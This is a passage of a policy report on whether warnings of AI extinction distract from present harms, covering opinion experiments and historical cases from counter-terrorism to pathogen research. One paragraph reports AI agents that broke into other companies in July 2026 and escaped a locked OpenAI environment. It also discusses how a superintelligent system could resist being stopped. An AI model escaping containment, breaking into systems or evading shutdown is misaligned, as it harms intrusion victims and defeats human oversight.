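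Bareis and colleagues add that the academic case for existential risk is weak. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. Some authors make the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, and one expects AI to become aware of its "own mortality". Few consider who owns the data centres or how institutions would respond. Bareis and colleagues would rather regulators looked at how companies and governments use AI now, since any future danger would have to grow out of that. However, they searched only journals in two databases, which leaves out books such as Bostrom's, where much of the original argument appears. Their account of the politics is also doubtful in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into US policymaking, although he has publicly ridiculed such fears.

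Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the debate, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and makes politicians legislate for the future. For each claim they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

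They found little support. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Politicians kept working on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, saying it might burden companies and hold back innovation. Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as more extreme dangers. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding, grew or held steady.

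This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have disappeared from politics. It is a weaker answer to the claim that they would otherwise have received more attention, because attention to them may have grown and still be lower than it would have been. Experiments are better suited to testing that second claim. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter.

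Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel has made the two sides look further apart than they are. Both want companies to be accountable and to assess the effects of their systems, and they support many of the same laws. A rule that serves both sides' aims, such as a duty to test models before release, takes little away from either.

### The technopanic argument

A technopanic is a wave of exaggerated fear about a new technology. GZERO Media mentions scribes who destroyed early printing presses, and newspapers that warned of radio's effect on children. If people have repeatedly feared new technologies that turned out well, they should distrust their fear of AI.

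The argument is more serious when applied to regulation, because frightened legislators may pass a law that prevents more good than harm. Patients, for example, rarely know that a rule has kept a treatment from them, so legislators will hear too little about the benefits their rules prevent. Newsom's veto rested partly on a similar concern.

One reply is that a list of mistaken panics proves little without a list of warnings that were right. Doctors warned about asbestos for decades before any country banned it. The source of a warning also matters, because many of those who warn about AI are building it and stand to gain from its success, unlike the scribes who feared for their jobs. Even a real panic can lead to a good rule, so anyone who claims that a particular law cancels more benefits than it protects still has to estimate both. GZERO Media makes no such estimate, and doesn't use the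 history of panics to oppose regulation. It calls the leaders' rhetoric exaggerated but wants an independent international body for AI, modelled on a central bank.

### Sincere but wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings that AI poses a real and imminent danger of extinction are "sincere but simply wrong", and that they make AI less safe. They think AI mainly amplifies weaknesses that societies already have, such as poor defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. They argue that governments should strengthen those defences, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. In their view, public debate about superintelligence draws effort away from this work and towards technical methods for controlling AI, which would not stop a natural virus.

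Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument that AI can only destroy humanity with the help of human failings such as carelessness or malice. On this view, there are already good reasons to reduce those failings, so nobody needs to devote many resources to studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study a takeover to learn which failings matter most, and that with a superintelligent system there might be no second chance.

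Others expect people to notice the danger in time and stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had led Google, asked whether people wouldn't simply turn the machines off, though he has since become more worried about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before they build such a system. They are much less hopeful about stopping one that already exists, because a superintelligent system could persuade people to help it, or find money and computing power without them. The agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 were far less capable than that, but still escaped from an environment that OpenAI had locked.

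Whether warnings of extinction do harm also depends on what would happen without them, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply evidence against their own position. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At $2 for everyone alive, that is about $16 billion a year, against a loss of roughly $4.5 trillion. Preparation would have paid for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every 280 years, even without counting the lives saved. Despite the sober warning and the favourable sums, most governments did very little before COVID-19.

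## What experiments and surveys show about the effect on public opinion

Experiments can separate the effect of a frightening description from the effect of the danger itself. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, so the groups are alike on average beforehand, and a clear difference in their answers afterwards comes from the text. Speeches and laws rarely allow such a clean comparison. Most participants are ordinary citizens, who don't write impact assessments, but their views matter because in a democracy voters are part of the audience that has to accept a claim of threat.

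### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

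Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic danger, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

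The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's length. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
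|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would appear statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

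If the risk of extinction distracted people from present harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 points in May, and it just misses the threshold. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May but not a much smaller one. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be a more accurate title for the article, though the data do count against any strong version of the claim that people are distracted.

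However, they count against it only for individual readers. The control group read nothing, so the estimates show the effect of reading about extinction in addition to whatever else is on someone's mind. They do not measure what is lost when legislators spend their time on extinction instead of discrimination.

In June, people rated AI as less capable of causing catastrophe than of causing present harms or benefits, and catastrophe as less likely. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of the other outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with any calculation in which extinction costs quadrillions of dollars. The scale may partly explain the similar ratings, since someone who gives job losses an eight can give the end of humanity at most a ten. Such ratings can show that concern has changed, but they don't measure the magnitudes that a cost-benefit analysis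 needs.

The second experiment also asked about support for AI policies, but the main text reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. It does not estimate whether the catastrophe headlines made people think less of AI's benefits, which is closer to what securitisation theory predicts.

### Which warnings people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

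The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This meant respondents had to choose between messages even if they would have rated them all highly. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

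The method measures only relative appeal. One of the 18 messages would rank last even if all of them were persuasive, so the test doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and other messages about extinction might have scored differently too.

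Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result. They want to build public pressure for AI rules, and they had already argued that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to unprecedented dangers. They call the test a validation of that argument, although they admit having no direct experimental evidence of those psychological mechanisms for AI. But they take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no reason to want the public to be indifferent to it.

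Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This fits Buzan and Wæver's suspicion that humanity is a weaker referent object than a state, but it could also be because weapons are easier to picture than a machine takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers. They concede that this could fail and produce little more than age limits on chatbots. If it succeeded, the effect of existential framing would be harder to trace. A law that its promoters wanted partly because they feared extinction would reach the legislature as a measure to protect children, and an official assessing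 it might count the benefits to children but leave out any reduction in the risk of extinction.

### From concern to views on policy

Greater concern affects regulation only if it changes what people want done. In an experiment published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tried to change people's views of AI with a single sentence and accompanying pictures. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI further was 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful sentence, 58 per cent among those who read neither, and 55 per cent among those who read the alarming one.

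Longer texts seem to change opinion more. In a May 2024 experiment with a representative sample of 3,165 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while others read only a definition. The articles changed people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. But the risks they described were in areas such as schooling and health care, so the experiment provides little evidence about how warnings of extinction affect opinion.

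Messages can also change views on public spending. In an online experiment about AI and the environment, negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies, while positive messages did the reverse. We would expect people who weigh costs and benefits to want more regulation after learning of a drawback, so this change is not a sign that they have stopped weighing them.

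### Choosing between safety and innovation

Regulating AI is popular when people are asked about it on its own. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 whether AI requires regulation, and the average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. But people answering that question can favour safety without giving up any innovation. To find out which they would put first, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random.

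For example, one proposal might aim to make people safer from AI harms; technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally. The other might aim to strengthen innovation; governments would develop it, and it would apply internationally. The respondent has to pick one and therefore give something up. Each person made nine such choices, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

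Lundgren and Tallberg inferred how much people valued safety, rather than asking them to state it, by comparing how often they chose proposals aimed at safety with how often they chose proposals aimed at innovation. The proposals' other features varied at random, so their effects cancelled out on average. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of selection by 12.5 percentage points, while government authority and international scope each raised it by 2.9 points. A safety proposal with neither government authority nor international scope had a predicted chance of selection of 53 per cent, against 47 per cent for an innovation proposal with both. On average, people would give up their preferred regulator and their preferred level of government to get safety.

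The table gives the results by country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and brackets mark estimates too close to zero to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
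| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The preference for safety is large in rich democracies and close to zero in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in those two countries give more priority to economic growth. Without the survey weights that correct for who took part, the Chinese and Indian estimates become statistically significant but remain modest.

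Some of the choices probably did not reflect strong preferences. People picked the proposal on the left 55.8 per cent of the time, 11.6 points more often than the one on the right, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as whether it aimed at safety. Random assignment keeps this from distorting the averages. When people rated each proposal separately, those that aimed at safety scored only about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint.

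People who saw AI as risky leaned more strongly towards safety, which is consistent with securitisation theory. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign these beliefs at random, so this can't show that frightening people would make them choose safety. A cautious person might hold both views without ever having heard a warning about AI.

The experiment also did not tell respondents how much innovation they would give up by choosing safety, and those who chose it might have expected to lose very little. Conjoint designs can include a price as another feature. Suppose every extra $100 a year in costs per household lowered a proposal's chance of selection by 5 points. The 12.5 points that safety adds would then be worth about $250 a year to the average household, and an economist could compare that sum with the cost of an actual rule. Lundgren and Tallberg varied three features, none of which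 was a cost, so their results show which aim people put first but not how much they would give up for it.

### When the question names a rival

Telling people about a "race with China" might have the opposite effect on their opinions from warning them about extinction, because national securitisation can favour faster AI development. None of the studies above tested this by randomly telling only some participants that their country was in a race, but they do contain a few indirect clues.

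Before making choices about warfare, everyone read that AI might bring advantages on the battlefield and that critics feared an arms race. The preference for safety was 13.7 points for warfare, slightly more than the 12.1 points for the workplace and 11.8 for policing. It should have been smaller for warfare if a military setting made people put their country's technological edge first. The preference for international rules was also strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points. However, autonomous weapons frighten people for reasons specific to those weapons, and the text did not name an enemy.

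People in five of the seven countries surveyed favoured international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with research on trade and the environment, where opinion follows a country's competitive position. People may be more willing to share control of a technology when their own country isn't ahead in it.

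Pollsters can put the choice more bluntly, and the results then depend heavily on the wording. If a pollster asks whether the government should make AI safe even if China gets ahead, a majority for safety could mean that people accept losing the lead, or that they don't believe China would overtake the United States. If the pollster instead asks whether to keep ahead of China even if some safety rules have to wait, the same people may well agree, because "some" rules sounds harmless. Readers need to know the exact question and who paid for the poll, because a sponsor with a stake in the debate can choose the wording that suits it.

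The answers a survey offers also affect its results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier surveys of the American public, reports that concern about AI consistently outweighs excitement. But when a survey lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, a substantial proportion do. A poll that only lets people choose between safety and victory over China makes this group look more decided than they are.

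### Whether people still count the cost

A warning can raise support for a rule in two ways. It can persuade people that the rule's benefits are larger, in which case they would still reject the rule if its costs were high enough. Or it can lead them to give the costs little weight, as securitisation theory predicts. Either effect could raise average support, and the experiments can't show which occurred because none of them measures how much cost people would accept.

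A better experiment would vary both the description of AI and the cost of a proposed rule. The figures below are invented to show what each result would look like.

| What participants read about AI | Support if the rule costs $50 billion | Support if it costs $200 billion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral description | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| A warning, and they still weigh costs | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
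| A warning, and they stop weighing costs | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

In the second row, the warning makes the rule more popular at either price, but people are as sensitive to cost as before. In the third row, they hardly react to cost, much as people in the electric-shock experiment hardly reacted to the probability of the shock. To test national securitisation too, the researchers could add a text about a rival and ask about a crash programme to build AI as well as a safety rule.

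The experiment would be more informative with officials as participants. The same study of local US officials surveyed them in 2022 and again in 2023, so researchers can reach people in government. However, they cannot tell from such a survey how a particular description affected officials' views. Officials may also differ from the public. In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these, and found that the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the privileged group. These respondents are not necessarily officials, but they resemble senior civil servants and company managers more than the average respondent does.

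An experiment on officials would still measure opinions, and the law can require or waive an analysis of costs and benefits regardless of what officials think. Similarly, a survey of a company's engineers won't show whether managers weighed the benefits of a release against its dangers before approving it.

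## Earlier cases: counter-terrorism, nuclear weapons, nuclear power and pathogen research

Records of earlier dangers show how governments made decisions once they had accepted that something threatened survival. Terrorists and hostile nuclear powers are human enemies, while most reactor accidents and laboratory leaks involve no enemy. If treating a danger as a security matter displaces the weighing of costs and benefits, the records should show less weighing where governments saw an enemy.

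### Counter-terrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, deals with natural disasters as well as terrorism. This allows an unusual comparison of how the same department handles dangers that do and don't involve an enemy.

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, how well the Department of Homeland Security analysed risk. The council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art. These models rested on extensive data, and analysts had checked them against real events. The council's committee found none of the department's other methods yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether their results were valid and reliable.

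The contrast fits securitisation theory, but the National Research Council attributed much of it to the nature of the danger. Engineers may have 50 to 100 years of flow records for a river, and can look for traces of older floods in the landscape. Terrorist attacks leave no comparable record, and terrorists adapt. The department often calculated risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. For a flood, these are the chance of high water, the chance that the levee fails and the damage if it does. An analyst can estimate the three separately and multiply them, because a higher levee doesn't change the rainfall. But posting guards at one railway station may lead an attacker to choose another, so the council concluded that simple multiplication was inadequate for terrorism.

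Missing data and clever enemies explain why the estimates were poor. They are a weaker explanation for the poor documentation and lack of outside review, although secrecy accounts for some of that, and they don't explain why the department passed up studies it could have done. Mueller and Stewart (2011) give two examples in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. Congress's audit office said a cost-benefit analysis of full-body airport scanners was important, but the department began installing the scanners in 2010, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year, apparently without one. The auditors also asked for an analysis of a plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the analysis would be useful but said it would strain its resources, although Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could finish it within a year.

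When the department ranked targets for protection, it often gave up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added them. A stadium that nobody would ever attack could score 80, while a likely target with less at stake might score 50. Adding the points also let officials rank projects without asking whether any was worth its cost.

#### Mueller and Stewart's break-even calculation

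Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, who studies the reliability of infrastructure, wanted to know whether the extra spending since 2001 was worthwhile. They wrote the yearly benefit of security as

benefit = attacks per year × loss per attack × reduction in risk

They set the benefit equal to the cost and solved for the number of attacks:

attacks per year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

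For the cost they took $75 billion a year: $50 billion in extra federal spending on homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent of the original total. For the loss they took $100 million, a high figure for a typical small attack. The result is

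$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks per year

The article overstates its result by saying that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 attacks. If the spending removes 45 per cent of the risk, it has to stop 750 of them, which is still about two a day. At $100 million each, 750 attacks come to $75 billion. The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks.

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks there would have to be without any security measures | Attacks the new spending would have to stop |
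|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small bombing | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005, at a high estimate | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb in a port | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 13 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

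Most of the assumptions favour the spending. The $75 billion excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, private companies' security costs, time lost in airport queues, and an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drove short distances to avoid those queues.

The method can justify some security spending. In a later version, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), the two applied it to the FBI's counter-terrorism budget of about $3 billion a year. If the FBI's work removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would pay for itself by countering one attack on the scale of those in 2001 every 60 years. They accept that some readers will find this plausible. Reinforced cockpit doors also appeared to be worth their cost.

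#### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that there may have been few attacks because security measures deterred people from trying. The break-even figure of 750 a year already counts deterred attacks as ones the spending stopped, so the disagreement is over whether that figure is absurd. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined attacker can easily find an unguarded target, and that few plots came to light in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. The second point is persuasive, though it covers only a short period when the plotters' networks were under heavy pressure.

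Attackers who adapt are harder to account for, because the calculation multiplies the same kinds of quantities that the National Research Council said analysts couldn't treat as independent. Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to predict how often terrorists will strike, but it still needs a fixed figure for the reduction in risk. If guards halve the chance of an attack at one station and the attackers move to the next, the true reduction is zero and the spending is harder to justify. It would be easier to justify if cutting the budget encouraged new attackers.

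Terrorism also does harm by frightening people, and Mueller and Stewart count some of this harm. They attribute $200 billion in losses to the September 2001 attacks, of which only about $20 billion is for loss of life and $30 billion for physical damage. Most of the rest is lost economic output. A study for the department suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at about $14 million, twice the usual figure. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), Mueller and Stewart calculate that, at this value, total domestic counter-terrorism spending of about $100 billion a year would have to prevent around 7,000 deaths annually to be justified. Islamist terrorists had killed 19 people in the United States since 2001. Readers who want to value fear more highly would have to multiply its value many times over to change the result.

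The calculation is weakest at the bottom of the table. Someone who thinks that, without any security measures, a nuclear bomb would go off in New York once every 50 years expects a loss of $100 billion a year. Removing 45 per cent of that loss is worth $45 billion, more than half the cost of the whole programme. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears this should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. That seems right, but in saying so they concede that a typical attack can be a poor guide when most of the expected harm comes from the worst attack.

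In 2008 the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, called the struggle against terrorism a "significant existential" one. They also argue that such claims, if people accept them, prevent sensible evaluation. They don't test this, but they point out that Britain, which seemed to face a greater domestic threat, spent proportionately less than half as much as the United States, and that its politicians didn't appear to suffer for it.

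The weighing of costs and benefits could also resume later. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Homeland Security should have asked for public comment before making body scanners a standard part of airport screening. In 2013, after years of using the scanners, the department published a proposed rule with a break-even analysis.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a technology, but governments built them because of human enemies, and those enemies shaped how officials treated the costs. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) estimated that the United States had spent nearly $5.5 trillion, in 1996 prices, on nuclear weapons and related programmes since 1940. It also found that the government had never tried to track the total.

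Officials did weigh costs within the programme. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith describe how Pentagon analysts in the 1960s calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30 per cent of its population and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. With 800 warheads, these figures rose only to 39 and 77 per cent. Such small gains helped the Pentagon argue against a much larger force. This resembles the lexical ranking described earlier, because deterrence came first and the analysts then compared the costs of different ways to provide it.

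#### Sears on failed attempts to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, who had argued for a security policy centred on humanity, asked in his doctoral thesis why states so often fail to take exceptional measures against threats to the whole species. He studied three cases: attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the thesis abstract.

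The atomic case shows the problem most clearly. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States offered to give up its own bombs once the system worked, and wanted no state to be able to veto punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. Each side's plan would have required the other to take the greater risk at the start, and the talks stalled.

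In Sears's account, rivalry between the great powers defeated such attempts when governments described the danger as a threat to the nation instead of to humanity, because fear of the rival then outweighed fear of the weapon. He thought three conditions helped to decide which description won:

- how stable the distribution of power between states was
- how much power domestic groups had to persuade the state, and what they wanted
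- what political leaders believed about the threat

The explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a simpler one. Two governments that already distrust each other will tend to talk about national danger and reject agreements, even if the talk doesn't cause the rejection. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right, especially as one of them is unfinished.

It is also debatable which cases count as failures. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reports that Sears believed the great powers had come to accept biological weapons, but not climate change or AI, as an existential threat that required extraordinary action. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is also awkward for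 Sears's theory, because it followed a policy review that questioned their military value, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal. The great powers may agree most easily to protect humanity when they give up little by doing so, which would mean that they had weighed the costs after all.

Other scholars explain the survival of nuclear weapons differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its identity. A country that thinks of itself as a nuclear power may find disarmament threatening even if it would be safer without the weapons.

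#### How nuclear weapons became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to examine how a dangerous technology becomes hard to remove. Its explanation rests partly on Collingridge's dilemma about when to control a new technology. Leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, and some people called for a world government. But President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger, and Stalin seems never to have considered such a step. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defence around the bomb.

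The other part of the answer is who benefits. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, which benefits those alive today. If deterrence fails, the war will be far worse, and most of the expected harm falls on other countries and future generations. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the risk is about 8 per cent over a president's eight years in office, 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Each government can reasonably prefer to keep its weapons for a few more years, and the next government will face the same choice.

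In this account, the problem is a cost-benefit calculation that leaves out most of the people who would be harmed. The article doesn't claim that voters deliberately make this calculation. In surveys from the Cold War and since, many Americans and Russians said there was a sizeable chance that a nuclear war would kill them, but few named it as one of their country's main problems. They tended to see it as a distant danger or one they could do nothing about.

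AI could become permanent in the same way if the danger in any one year looked small and the profits were immediate. It would differ from nuclear weapons if the danger lay mainly in a single transition, after which people either had safe systems or did not. But safety might have to be maintained indefinitely, and then the yearly risk would keep adding up.

### Nuclear power

Civilian reactors use the same physics as nuclear weapons, and a severe accident could make a large area uninhabitable. Yet US law lets regulators weigh cost in some decisions about how safe reactors should be, and bars them from considering it at all in others.

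The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission, which licenses reactors, may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The court added that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and that the commission may consider cost when it asks for safety measures beyond adequate protection.

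The case concerned the backfit rule, which governs changes that the commission orders at plants it has already licensed. The court struck down the 1985 version because its wording left room for cost to influence the basic level of protection. The commission rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it the following year. A proposed change now goes through these steps:

1. If the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection, or to comply with existing requirements, the commission can order it without a cost-benefit test.
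2. Otherwise, the change must bring a substantial increase in safety or security.
3. The increase must also justify the cost.

Suppose a new valve costs $20 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident by one in a million. Over 20 years the expected benefit is $10 million, so the valve fails the test. If the commission decides that the plant is not adequately safe without the valve, the owner has to install it anyway. The rule therefore gives safety absolute priority until the plant is adequately safe, and allows trade-offs between safety and cost only above that level.

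Neither Congress nor the commission has precisely defined "adequate protection", though a great deal depends on whether a measure is considered necessary for it. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the commission decided that adequate protection required US plants to have extra equipment for cooling their reactors during a long loss of power, and it ordered this in March 2012. That November its staff recommended also requiring filters at 31 reactors with designs similar to those at Fukushima, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas in an accident. The staff treated the filters as going beyond adequate protection. They calculated that the cost exceeded the benefits they could quantify, but argued that other benefits justified it. In 2015 the commission dropped the idea of requiring filters.

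Even a shocking accident therefore did not end the weighing of costs and benefits, although it helped to exempt some measures from it. This is hard to explain by good data alone, because severe reactor accidents are very rare and engineers have to estimate their probability by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. Mueller and Stewart point out that such analysis also considers deliberate attacks. But reactor designs change slowly and engineers understand how they fail, which makes their estimates more credible than they would be for an entirely new technology.

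The commission's calculations had a narrower purpose than a full assessment of nuclear energy. A backfit analysis would include the millions that a plant's owner might spend on a safety measure. But if stricter rules helped to prevent a new reactor from being built, and a coal plant ran in its place, the analysis of each rule would be unlikely to include the deaths from the coal plant's air pollution. In 2024, half a century after the commission's founding, Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy to society.

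### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would let them spread more easily. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The work might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

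Estimates of the probabilities differed as widely as they do for AI. In an article calling for a moratorium, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, because a pandemic, though unlikely, could kill so many people. At $13.7 million per death, even the lower figure comes to $27 billion, far more than any laboratory's budget. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, estimated in reply that an accident in his laboratory was almost inconceivable, even over billions of years.

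In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Officials could exempt a project if public health or national security urgently required it.

The government used the pause to commission a risk-benefit assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which published its final report in 2016. The report estimated how much more dangerous altered viruses would be than natural ones, and found that only some kinds of alteration would add substantially to the risk. It focused on these comparisons rather than the absolute chance of a pandemic because there was little reliable data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It described the benefits mostly in words, so nobody could subtract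 the risks from them, but it did help officials identify the small group of experiments that were most worrying. An advisory board then recommended extra oversight for that group, and said that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify their risks.

The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new framework in December 2017, and the funding pause ended. Before funding an experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, officials had to judge that its potential benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would be equally effective. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to do the research. However, the framework covered few projects, and critics complained that the department made its decisions largely out of public view.

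COVID-19 and the argument over whether it came from a laboratory changed the politics of pathogen research. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order called for stronger oversight and presented the research as a danger to American lives, but it did not commission another assessment of risks and benefits.

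The two pauses are a useful comparison because they affected similar research. The government stopped the work in 2014 to weigh its costs and benefits, and in 2025 to write stricter rules. This looks like a shift from weighing to security, though the stronger language isn't its only possible cause. By 2025 the 2016 report already existed, and a pandemic had given people new reasons to worry about laboratory accidents.

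### What the cases suggest about AI

The table compares the four cases on whether officials weighed costs and benefits, what they included, and who bore the burden of proof.

| | Did officials weigh costs and benefits? | What did they include? | Who had to prove their case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-terrorism | Seldom for the main programmes; later for airport scanners, after a court ruling | Mostly the consequences of an attack; less on likelihood or on what a measure would achieve | People who wanted to spend less |
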